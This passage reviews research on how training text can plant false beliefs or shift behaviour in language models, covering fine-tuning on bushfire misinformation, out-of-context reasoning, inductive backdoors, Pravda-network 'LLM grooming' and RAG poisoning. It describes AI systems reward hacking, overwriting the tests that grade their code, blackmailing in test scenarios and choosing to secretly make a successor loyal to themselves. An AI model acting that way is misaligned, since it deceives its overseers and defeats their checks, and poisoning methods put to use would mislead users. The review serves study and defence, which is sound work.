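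The researchers trained one small model on three versions of the same text. The first included excerpts from Facebook posts containing the false claim, the second included corrected versions of those excerpts, and the third had only neutral text in their place. The main text calls the model Qwen3.5, but the appendix repeatedly calls it Qwen2.5-1.5B. The appendix is probably right, since it gives the detailed training settings.

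The false excerpts made up 1.76% of the training tokens, much less than in the game but far more than the 0.001% to 0.1% in the pretraining experiments. All three versions also correctly stated that 183 people had faced legal action, so a model could learn the number 183 without seeing a false post.

After training, each model answered 12 questions about the fires, such as a request for a short news brief on the police update. None of the questions stated that police had arrested anyone for arson, and ten did not mention arson or deliberate lighting at all. Each version was trained three times, giving 36 answers per version. Two people who didn't know which model had written each answer marked whether the answer claimed that police had arrested people for arson, and they agreed every time.

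| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests |
|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

The original model made no such claims. With the false posts, between 2 and 8 of the 12 answers in each run asserted arrests. Even the lowest count fell between the two controls' totals of 3 and 1 across all their runs. Requests for a briefing were affected most, with 7 of 9 answers asserting arrests.

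Only 7 of the 15 answers gave 183 as the number of people arrested for arson. The others gave 13, 18 or 133. A developer who searched the model's answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

Training on the corrected posts didn't teach models the right number either. These models often answered correctly that police had charged people over deliberately lit fires, but tended to put the count at 14. They gave a wrong number of people charged in 18 of 36 answers, about as often as the models trained on false posts (17 of 36). With both kinds of posts, models learned what had supposedly happened to these people more reliably than how many there were.

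### The wording and the number

The false posts inflated the number and described various legal actions as arrests for arson. To separate the effects of these changes, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that combined each number with each wording, and trained three models on each combination. Each model answered four questions that the researchers had written before training.

| Wording in training | Number in training | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
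|---|---|---|---|
| Charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 24 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Arrested for arson | 24 | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 183 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Arrested for arson | 183 | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The models learned the false framing, that people were arrested rather than charged, about as well with the correct number as with the inflated one. They could also learn the inflated number without the false framing. On the longer set of 12 questions, models trained on the arrest wording again said that people were arrested, with either number (14 and 16 of 36 answers), while models trained on the charge wording never did. The false framing also replaced the accurate one. On the four main questions, models trained on the charge wording described people as charged in at least half of their answers, compared with none for models trained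 on the arrest wording.

A fact-checker who compares only the figures in a text with official figures would therefore miss the framing. However, "24 people arrested for arson" is close to the truth. Many readers would take it to mean, loosely, that police had charged 24 people with deliberately lighting fires, though it omits that the charges were unproven. The phrase shows that a model can learn a framing without a false figure, but it is only mild misinformation. The original claim was seriously misleading because it called people who had dropped a cigarette or broken a fire ban "arsonists".

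Tian and Rizoiu compare the result to human memory, since people tend to remember the gist of a story longer than its exact details. A simpler explanation may be that "arrested for arson" is a common phrase that a small model can easily reproduce, whereas 183 is an arbitrary number that the model can confuse with other numbers in the text.

### Decisions that depend on the number

The models' estimates were still unsafe to use after the models lost the exact number. In the experiment with the Facebook posts, the researchers asked how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, then checked whether each answer was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The true figure is 24.

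Early in training, the models exposed to the false posts answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies. By the end they did so in 3, mostly because they had switched to 133. Both 183 and 133 are above both thresholds, so the switch did not correct any outcomes. Wrong outcomes rose from 78 to 86 of 96 because the numbers in other replies had increased.

The false posts made the decisions worse, but they didn't cause all of these errors, because the model was already bad at this question. Models trained on neutral text produced 68 wrong outcomes, up from 55 earlier in their training, and those trained on corrected posts produced 48. No model in any group gave the correct figure at the end. Each reply counts as two outcomes because the researchers applied two thresholds to it.

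These bushfire results all come from one family of claims in one small model, with three training runs per condition. The wording effect is the most dependable finding because it went in the same direction in all three runs, but its size is uncertain.

The false account was also easy to override with information in the prompt. When a prompt explained the difference between the police's legal categories without giving any headcounts, none of 12 answers from the models trained on false posts asserted arrests for arson, though three still gave a wrong number of people charged. An assistant that fetches an accurate source before answering might therefore avoid repeating the story, but the false version would remain in its weights and could affect answers it gives without a source.

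## Can true or harmless statements shift a model's behaviour?

Some training text changes how a model behaves even though a fact-checker would find little in it to correct. The text may only describe how someone behaves, or list facts that are harmless individually. Researchers call the ability behind this out-of-context reasoning. The model acts on something it read in training, although the prompt doesn't contain it and may refer to it only indirectly.

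### A chatbot that answers in German

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early demonstration. The team trained GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German, but included no examples of the chatbots' replies. They then asked the model in English how Pangolin would reply to a question about the weather, and counted a German reply as a success.

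Repeating each description 300 times had no clear effect. The model scored at most 6% across the seven chatbots, compared with 2% before training, and the team attributes the difference to noise in the grading. Using 300 paraphrases of each description instead raised the score to 17%. Larger models did better, and models of every size were better at reciting a description than at acting on it.

In a harder version, the prompt named only the company that makes Pangolin, so the model had to combine two documents. The best model averaged 9%. However, GPT-3 models succeeded with one wording of the prompt, answering in German most of the time, even though the prompt shared no keywords with the document about German.

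*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) suggests why paraphrases help. Models learned facts from plain sentences such as "The capital of X is Y", then had to complete a slightly different form that ended in a colon. Pythia-410M got 2.4% right, and the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B got 48.2%. Slocum and colleagues' results with varied documents are consistent with this finding.

Berglund and colleagues also showed that a description can change what a model learns later. They used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model to write film reviews, with up to 1 point for a positive tone and a hidden bonus of 10 for writing in German. The model that had already been trained on descriptions of Pangolin soon wrote in German 88% of the time. A control model trained the same way but without those descriptions never learned to get the bonus.

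### Facts that add up to a person

In later experiments, narrow training changed models' behaviour more broadly. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reviews several of them, including two by Betley and colleagues. In one, a model trained to write insecure code became misaligned in conversations unrelated to code, meaning that it acted against what its developers and users want. In the other, a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to act as if it were from the 19th century even when the topic wasn't birds.

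*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), the source of the bird experiment, also reports an experiment with biographical facts. The training set was a small number of harmless questions and answers about a historical figure, and no single fact identified the person. According to the forum post *in context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, the model could take on that figure's persona in unrelated conversations and answer questions about ethics or daily life differently, sometimes in harmful ways.

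The post connects this to a theory by Bigelow and colleagues, in which a model weighs up which persona is producing a text and each new piece of evidence adds to a running total:

log odds after = log odds before + sum of log [P(fact | this person) / P(fact | someone else)]

In an invented example, the odds start at a million to one against a given person, and each fact is three times as likely to come from that person as from anyone else. After ten facts the odds are still 17 to 1 against, but after sixteen they are 43 to 1 in favor. On this account, a persona can take over quite suddenly, and someone who checks the facts one at a time will find only weak evidence in each.

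It is less clear that an outsider could shift a model's behaviour this way through web pages. The facts came as fine-tuning examples, which teach a model how to answer, whereas an ordinary biography on a web page teaches it about someone else.

### Documents about reward hacking

Hu and colleagues studied documents about reward hacking that are closer to web text. They had a Claude model write two sets, one about an invented Claude that games its score whenever it can and the other about an invented Claude that never does. The documents are harmless in the sense that they contain no exploits to copy, but their central claims are fiction. Both sets use terms related to AI and reward hacking about equally often, so exposure to the vocabulary alone can't explain why models trained on one set behaved differently from models trained on the other.

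The team then gave the models tasks that tempted them to cut corners, such as writing a highly persuasive review of a phone from its specifications. In the largest model of one series, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the documents about a cheating Claude, and fell to 3.5% after those about an honest one. Claude Haiku's rate changed similarly, rising from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and falling to 2.9% after the second. Two other models each showed no response to one of the sets. Some of the grading criteria were loose enough that an honest answer could count as a hack, for instance if it used pretentious language.

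A more serious hack was to overwrite the tests that graded the model's own code. After light training that rewarded only the format of answers, Haiku models that had been trained on text about a cheating Claude tried this in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for models trained on neither set.

Realistic post-training removed most of this. Attempts to overwrite the tests fell to or near zero, and deceptive behaviour returned to normal except under one scheme, where deceptive reasoning remained at 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Ordinary reward hacking stayed slightly higher under every scheme, but Hu and colleagues caution that some of these increases may not be significant. Supervised fine-tuning removed more than reinforcement learning did. The team tested the two separately and expects a company using both to remove more.

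However, the effects of earlier training can persist even when a model looks normal. After one kind of supervised fine-tuning, all the models rarely reasoned about reward. After further training in an environment that rewarded hacks, all of them hacked more, but those previously trained on text about Claude cheating reasoned about seeking reward much more often than the others.

### Text about AI in pretraining

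In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues varied the text from the beginning of training. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, the last 50 billion in midtraining. For one model they removed most text about AI, which was about 9% of the pretraining data. For others they added generated documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and takes either the aligned or the misaligned option.

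Each test question had two options. In one question, an AI designing its successor could follow its developers' goals or secretly make the successor loyal to its own goals. The documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 questions, and the team held out another 1,503. The table shows the percentage of the time that the models chose the misaligned option.

| Text about AI in training | Covered questions | Held-out questions | Covered questions after post-training |
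|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 39.6 | 41.0 |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 31.4 |
| Misaligned AI, added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Misaligned AI, added in midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 46.8 |
| Misaligned AI, added at the very end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 47.5 |
| Aligned AI, added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 12.4 |
| Aligned AI, added in midtraining only | 6.0 | 4.3 | 20.2 |
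| Aligned AI, added at the very end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14.4 |

A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time. The model trained with misaligned documents throughout chose it 50.8% of the time, and on the held-out questions it did so no more often than the model trained with ordinary text. This is weak evidence that it learned to prefer misaligned actions. Adding misaligned documents late in training provides much stronger evidence, because it raised the rate well above chance on both sets of questions with about a tenth as many tokens.

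Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning and preference training, both with safety examples. It cut the effect of misaligned documents added late in training from 29 points above the ordinary model to 6.5. The benefit of aligned documents added throughout fell only from 35.5 points to 28.6, perhaps because post-training pushes in the same direction. Surprisingly, the model that had read about misaligned AI throughout then chose misaligned options less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with more experience of bad behavior may be easier to train out of it. They could do only one training run per condition, so this result could also be due to chance.

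How closely the documents resembled the test seems to matter a lot. The team also tried fiction, including old novels rewritten to include a kindly AI companion, but it worked much less well than documents about the kinds of situations in the test questions.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) only partly replicated these results. The researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, then trained it to reason about mathematics, code and other problems, without any safety training. On the original questions, the aligned and misaligned documents still had the expected effects, but the differences were smaller.

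The model that had read about aligned AI and the model that had read about misaligned AI scored similarly on five of seven tests of chat behavior, and each did better on one of the other two. Both did at least as well as a model that had read neither set of documents, so the topic may have mattered more than what the documents claimed about it. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

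Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) got a larger effect with other documents in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained Claude models on texts about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of the character it wants Claude to have) and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of these reduced a model's rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%. Improvements of this kind lasted through reinforcement learning. The study differs from OpenAI's in the model, the documents and the post-training, and nobody has tried both sets of documents on the same model.

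### Premises, personas and imitation

A statement can affect a model's behavior in at least three ways. The model may use it as a premise, as when the model that had learned to bake cakes at 450 °F wrote code for an oven. The statement may instead change the model's idea of the assistant it is playing. If everything the model has read about AI assistants describes them as scheming, it becomes more likely to give a scheming answer. Or the model may just imitate the style of the text.

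Imitation is the easiest explanation to rule out. The descriptions of Pangolin were in English, so a model that answered in German wasn't copying them. Hu and colleagues' two sets of documents also shared much of their vocabulary. But in the bird experiment, the model was trained to write outdated names, so imitation of an old-fashioned style is harder to rule out.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested more directly whether a model's beliefs about AI assistants affect its behaviour. They generated 5,400 documents containing the claim that AI assistants naturally develop concern for animals, and another 5,400 that promoted animal welfare without mentioning AI. Models trained on the first set scored noticeably higher on a test of compassion toward animals than models trained on the second. However, the instructions for generating the AI documents also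 mentioned empathy for "non-human entities" more explicitly, which could explain some of the difference.

In a related experiment, Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a scenario that tempted it to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. Safety training had apparently improved the behaviour of a character named Claude more than the behaviour of AI systems in general. The team thinks that under other names, the model fell back on expectations from pretraining, including those from science fiction.

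The best sign that a premise learned in training can affect a model's behaviour comes from Hu and colleagues' documents about an honest Claude, some of which claimed that following the user's intent is the best way to get reward. After training on them, the largest model reasoned about reward more often (2.2% of responses, up from 0.5%) but hacked less. It seems to have learned both the goal of getting reward and the claim that following the user's intent achieves it. But the documents about a cheating Claude combined claims about Claude's character with claims about what earns reward, and Hu and colleagues didn't train separate models on each kind, so their results can't show how much each contributed.

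### Behavior that appears later

Testing a model right after it is trained on the documents can miss an effect that appears only after further training. For *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), Hahm, Jin and colleagues wrote 1,000 documents about each of several invented characters and mixed them with ordinary web text. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages people from having human friends. Models trained on this mix showed neither behavior.

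The researchers then fine-tuned the models on harmless science explanations in Ducky's style, and the models began urging users to let friendships drift away. Across three characters and two models, the behavior absent from the fine-tuning examples appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. Models with the same fine-tuning but without the documents didn't show this behavior. Fine-tuning on a similar but unrelated behavior, such as explaining science in another style, produced it in at most 10% of answers. Each rate comes from only 100 answers to ten questions.

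Fine-tuning wasn't always necessary. When a prompt told the model to explain science like a rubber duck, the model discouraged friendships in 45% of answers. This comes close to a backdoor, since the style request acts as a trigger.

Links between behaviors could also form chains. The team added documents about a second character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. After the rubber-duck fine-tuning, the model recommended whisky in 64% of answers, although no document mentioned both the duck style and whisky. A reviewer reading the documents one at a time could not have predicted this.

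Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used the same effect for a benign purpose. They trained one copy of a model on documents that attributed a set of cheese preferences to the cheeses' affordability, and another copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to support for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The first came to prefer cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second endorsed more pro-American political positions. The documents had a weaker effect without the cheese conversations.

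An attacker who relied on this would have to guess what the developer will later train the model to do, though some of that is easy to guess because most developers train assistants to be helpful and harmless. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's AI documents tied compassion for animals to helpful, honest and harmless assistants, but in their tests ordinary fine-tuning mostly weakened the effect. In a separate comparison, a model trained on pro-animal documents scored 76.8% on the compassion test before further training, against 40.4% for one trained on pro-animal questions and answers. After both were trained on 5,000 ordinary examples, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%.

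### Could an outsider do it?

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the text, how much of it to use and when in training to use it, whereas an outsider controls only the text. Hu and colleagues trained their models with three passes over 92 to 150 million tokens, directly after pretraining. They say their results do not indicate an immediate safety concern for current models, because the setup made the claims artificially prominent.

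Tice and colleagues used about 7.4 million misaligned documents for the full pretraining run. Graf and colleagues estimated that a comment has a 0.13% chance of being included in the data. At that rate, someone would have to try to plant text on about 5.7 billion pages to get that many documents in. After post-training, the model trained on the misaligned documents chose misaligned options less often than the ordinary model. The late additions needed far less text, but to imitate them an outsider would have to target sources that a developer selects for midtraining, such as the Wikipedia and Reddit material in Olmo 3.

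Hahm and colleagues used a more realistic number, 1,000 documents per character, which is equivalent to about 770,000 attempted pages. But they trained already finished models on these documents, in a collection much smaller than a pretraining set. No one has tested whether 1,000 documents would form the same links when scattered among trillions of tokens.

The training data may also contain descriptions that contradict the planted one. Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on contradictory descriptions of chatbots from two invented news sources, one of which agreed more often with the rest of the training data. When that source agreed 75% of the time, the model repeated its version for 92% of new chatbots. Berglund and colleagues tested only what the model recalled, not whether it acted on the descriptions. Slocum and colleagues' test of source authority included no contradictory descriptions.

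The strongest evidence that outsiders' text changes a model's behaviour comes from ordinary web text rather than an attack. When Tice and colleagues removed most ordinary web text about AI from the training data, misaligned choices fell by 14 percentage points, and after post-training the difference was still almost 10 points. There was far more of this text than one attacker could plant. The filter removed both neutral discussion and frightening stories, so the result doesn't show which of them made the difference.

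## Has this happened to deployed systems?

False web pages have changed what commercial chatbots tell people. In almost every public case, though, the chatbot seems to have fetched the page while answering, as with the BBC journalist's invented hot-dog ranking. No public case shows that a deliberate campaign planted a false belief in a commercial model's weights. The closest evidence is that several models seem to have picked up the slant of state media in training, from text written for human readers.

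### Telling training from retrieval

The simplest test of where a chatbot got a false claim is to repeat the question with web search switched off. If the claim disappears, it probably came from a fetched page. If it remains, the model may have learned it in training, but it may also have guessed or accepted the question's premise. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), an audit by the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, included the prompt "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Ukraine never banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, which was not available there. Six of ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact, many of them citing web pages. But a model that had never read the story could give much the same answer, because the question presupposes the ban.

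Dates can rule out training as the source of a false claim. In the same audit, which NewsGuard published on 6 March 2025, a chatbot cited an article of 20 February for a false story about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump. Two weeks is far too short to collect an article, train a model on it and release the model, so the chatbot must have retrieved the article. A claim that was online well before the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data end, could have come from either training or retrieval.

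An investigator can also compare a model whose training cutoff falls before a campaign with a later version. Versions differ in many ways, so the investigator would need to test both on the campaign's false claims and on equally plausible false claims that nobody had spread online. If the later version accepted more of the campaign's claims but no more of the others, training on the campaign's text would be a good explanation.

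The best evidence would come from searching the training data for the campaign's pages and training a matched control model without them, but only the developer of a commercial model can do this. Outsiders can instead test for memorisation by giving the model the opening of a document and checking whether it continues word for word. A long exact match suggests that the text was in the training data, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because models can reproduce only a small part of their training data. Even a match doesn't show that the model believes the text, since it may reproduce an article and still call its claims false.

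### The Pravda network

Much of the public argument about poisoned chatbots concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites that copy posts in bulk from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and official sites. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) describes the Finnish company CheckFirst's archive of 15,046,455 articles from the network, taken from 88 sites in 47 languages. The French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025, but in October 2026 the sites were still publishing around 18,000 articles a day.

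The term "LLM grooming" comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The group, a US nonprofit, uses it to mean placing text online in bulk so that language models absorb a particular view of the world. Its researchers found that the Pravda sites had no search function, unreliable scrolling and obvious machine-translation errors. The site aimed at the United States received 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. The researchers concluded that the sites were probably meant for search engines' crawlers and the programs that gather training data, rather than for human readers.

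That is a reasonable inference about the sites, but a network built to rank highly in search results, rather than to get into training data, would look much the same. VIGINUM had already found that this network used search engine optimisation. The American Sunlight Project named two other possible motives, which were to saturate the internet with pro-Russia material and to let people meet the same story in several places. It presented grooming as the most likely purpose but did not claim to have shown that it works.

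The network's best-known number, 3.6 million articles a year, is an extrapolation from 48 hours of publishing on ten of the 97 sites in early 2025. Sadeghi and Blachez, and much of the press after them, reported it as the network's output for 2024. CheckFirst's archive contains 6.8 million articles from 2025, 5.2 million from 2026, and only about 3 million from June 2023 to the end of 2024. The archive leaves out suspected duplicates and may have gaps, but 3.6 million looks too high for 2024 and was much too low for 2025.

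### A third of answers, or a twentieth?

In its audit, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims a third of the time. Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) put the figure at 5%.

| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the test | Published 6 March 2025 | 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
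| Prompts | 15 false claims, each in three styles | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Responses | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported the false claim | 33.55% | 5% (21 responses) |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12% (56 responses) | 8% (34 responses) |

The prompts probably explain much of the gap. NewsGuard either asked neutrally about a claim, asked for details as if it were true, or tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. The headline rate combines all three styles, according to the full text reprinted by the AI Incident Database (2025). Alyukov and colleagues reused five of the claims as plain questions, such as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Three of their other eight questions were about widely debunked stories, including whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine.

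The scoring also differed. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution. Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or a coding scheme, which makes it impossible to rescore NewsGuard's answers by Alyukov and colleagues' rule.

The two studies agree much more closely on how often chatbots linked to the network. On the five questions taken from NewsGuard, Alyukov and colleagues found Pravda links in 14 of 160 answers, or about 9%, compared with NewsGuard's 12%. Most of the disagreement is about how the chatbots used these pages.

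Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever is available. None of the 96 answers to their three broad questions linked to Pravda. All 34 links appeared in answers to narrower questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. In a smaller retest by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot also gave mainstream explanations when asked broadly about Russia's motives.

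This explanation fits the links better than it fits the false answers. By the study's percentages, Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, yet it never linked to a Pravda site. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 links but rarely endorsed the claims. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. The other false answers may have come from different web pages, the models' weights or guesswork. Alyukov and colleagues consider guesswork less likely because several chatbots got the same questions wrong and none invented a web address.

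The data void and grooming explanations can also both be true. If few pages discuss a topic, planted pages can dominate the search results, and they would face little competition in training too. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone could exploit such gaps deliberately, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material wholesale, whether or not other media have covered the story.

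Neither study shows what the models learned in training. Both tested chatbots as ordinary users encounter them, and Alyukov and colleagues asked for links in every prompt, which encourages a search. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", though elsewhere in the report they discuss saturating training data. Some of the coverage missed the distinction between the two. The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presents the claim about training data as established, although the audit could not test it.

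### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

The most direct follow-up is *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site makes collection easy by providing a file that explicitly allows crawlers and a sitemap that lists its pages.

Each crawl contains about two billion pages, so even if a single crawl included all 40,000 articles, they would make up only 0.002% of it before any filtering. They also cover many different stories, whereas Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents about a single claim. DFRLab is more confident than its evidence justifies when it predicts that the Pravda articles will "almost certainly skew" future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The finding it cites, that 250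 documents can compromise a model, concerns backdoors, not beliefs.

The researchers then ran memorisation tests on the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta that had not been through post-training. Its training data end in December 2023 and most Pravda articles are newer, so the test could not show whether any model has learned from them. Other propaganda gave mixed results:

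| Text | What Common Crawl held | Could the model recite it? |
|---|---|---|
| A January 2023 article on supposed US biolabs in Ukraine, from the Russian state outlet RT | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| "Reliable Russian News", part of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Sites of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms | Empty pages, because the text loads by script | No |
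| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release, circulated on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | Yes, almost word for word |

The RT article is the best evidence here that Russian propaganda has entered a widely used model's training data. However, RT published it for human readers, and DFRLab tested whether the model could continue the article, not whether it would tell a user that the laboratories exist. DFRLab takes the model's failure to continue text from Reliable Russian News as a sign that Meta's filters kept the text out, but those pages may have appeared in the training data too few times for the model to reproduce them.

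### What models learned from state media

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) provides stronger evidence of influence through training. The researchers collected about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected, and looked for long passages shared with CulturaX, a public training set made from web crawls. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 1.64%, matched. The share ranged from about 3% to 24% among documents mentioning Xi Jinping or other leaders and political institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would have missed most of this text.

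Commercial models were apparently also trained on these articles. Given the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from the articles, GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

The researchers tested the effect of such text by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on scripted news and then giving it ordinary English-language post-training. After training on 6,400 articles, the model answered questions in Chinese about China more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and random Chinese web pages had a similar but smaller effect. A slant learned in continual pretraining can therefore survive at least one round of post-training. The effect would probably be smaller in a model trained on the whole web, because this model had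 seen little Chinese before and the articles were added in a concentrated dose.

Nobody outside the companies can run that experiment on a commercial model, so the team compared answers across languages. If Chinese state media had influenced GPT-3.5, its answers should favour the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English. Nine raters compared pairs of answers, shown in the same language and without labels, and judged the originally Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time on questions that weren't about China. Across 37 countries with a language spoken mostly in that country, models' answers also favoured the government more in the local language where the press was less free. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

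Censorship could produce some of this pattern by removing criticism from the web, even without propaganda. Waight and colleagues count both as state control and say that none of their studies is decisive alone. Together, the studies make a good case that state control of the media has changed what commercial models say. They don't document a poisoning campaign. The researchers think the influence has so far been unintentional, and they measured favourability rather than belief in a particular false claim.

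The balance of news available for training is also changing. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched the FineWeb datasets for state-owned and state-funded media. In English, the share of these pages from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last jump occurred mostly because independent outlets began to block crawlers. But state media of all kinds made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, and the 93% includes Voice of America, which the underlying database reclassified as controlled that year. In Uyghur, however, state media supply 17.8% of all pages, and more than half of those come from controlled outlets.

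### Campaigns written for chatbots

Observers have had to infer the Pravda network's aim from the design of its sites, but leaked plans give more direct evidence of intent in another Russian operation. InternetUA's *РФ масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under US, British and EU sanctions. The plans describe Wikipedia-like reference sites, news outlets and invented think tanks, all meant to influence search engines and chatbots. The agency planned about 200,000 web pages for Germany, with hundreds of edits a month. It got at least three such sites online for Armenia before the hosting company blocked them.

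Publishing many encyclopedia-style pages would suit a plan to reach training data as well as search results, since many filters favour that kind of prose. But the documents record what a contractor proposed, and contractors have reason to promise a lot. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. The summary doesn't mention any test of whether a model learned from the sites.

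In July 2026, the British think tank Demos published an analysis of 3,000 answers from five AI models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an EU-sanctioned propaganda group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one answer in six supported or strengthened the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% rejected them. A model from the French company Mistral confirmed a false story about Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency at state power stations and cited the foundation's own article.

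Demos calls the method "RAG poisoning", in which someone places false material on respectable-looking sites for chatbots to find when they search. The Mistral answer fits this kind of attack on retrieval. The 31% are harder to classify, because an answer that names no source could come from a fetched page or the model's weights. Repeating those questions with search turned off would help distinguish the two.

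### From search results to training data

Crawlers for search engines and for training sets both tend to pick up pages that load without scripts, sit on sites with many links and appear in a site map. Preparing the Pravda sites for search engines therefore also helped get them into Common Crawl.

People outside the campaign can also spread its claims. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), DFRLab and CheckFirst counted more than 1,900 links to the network in 44 language editions of Wikipedia. Wikipedia is in most training sets, and text extraction usually discards the links but keeps the sentences they support. Someone might also paste a chatbot's false answer into an article or a forum post. A later crawl would then collect the claim from a site with no visible connection to the campaign, and a developer who had blocked every Pravda address would still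 train on it.

Retrieval can also work against a poisoning campaign in the long run. A chatbot that cites a false page attracts journalists and fact-checkers, whose articles then enter the same web crawls as the page. The next model's training data may contain far more coverage of the hot-dog hoax than text from the hoax itself. If nobody noticed a planted claim, there would be no such articles to counter it.

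### What the lack of a proven case means

To prove that a campaign planted a belief, someone would have to show that the model produces the claim without web search, that the campaign's text was in its training data, and that a similar model trained without that text doesn't produce the claim. For the Pravda network, outsiders have shown only that its pages are in Common Crawl.

Because training data is secret, the lack of a proven case is only weak evidence against small effects. An audit the size of the one by Alyukov and colleagues could hardly detect the shift of two or three percentage points that remained in Graf and colleagues' largest model. If the audit's 416 answers were independent, a rate near 5% would have a margin of error of about two points in either direction. The answers came from only 13 questions, so the real margin is probably wider.

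Large effects would be easier to notice. Researchers have been asking chatbots about well-known Russian falsehoods since at least 2024, and if a campaign had trained several major models to accept them firmly, the models should often repeat them in response to neutral questions, even without a web search. The Pravda network is a poor test of future attempts, though, because most of its articles are too recent to be in the training data of the models that outsiders have been able to examine. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers screened their Russian-language data for state propaganda without waiting for proof, citing the network as a reason.

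## Can filters and source records catch plausible false claims?

Other developers could follow TildeOpen's example and screen out planted claims early, since removing a document before training costs much less than retraining a model. But a filter can remove only text that differs from ordinary text in a way it measures, and few common filters measure whether a document is true.

### What the usual filters measure

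Developers built most pretraining filters to remove junk. In the pipeline that Graf and colleagues tested, the first rules cover surface features such as length, repetition and symbols. A language classifier then keeps the page if it gives English a probability above 0.65, and another rule requires at least two very common English words. An article claiming that California is larger than Texas can pass all of these rules.

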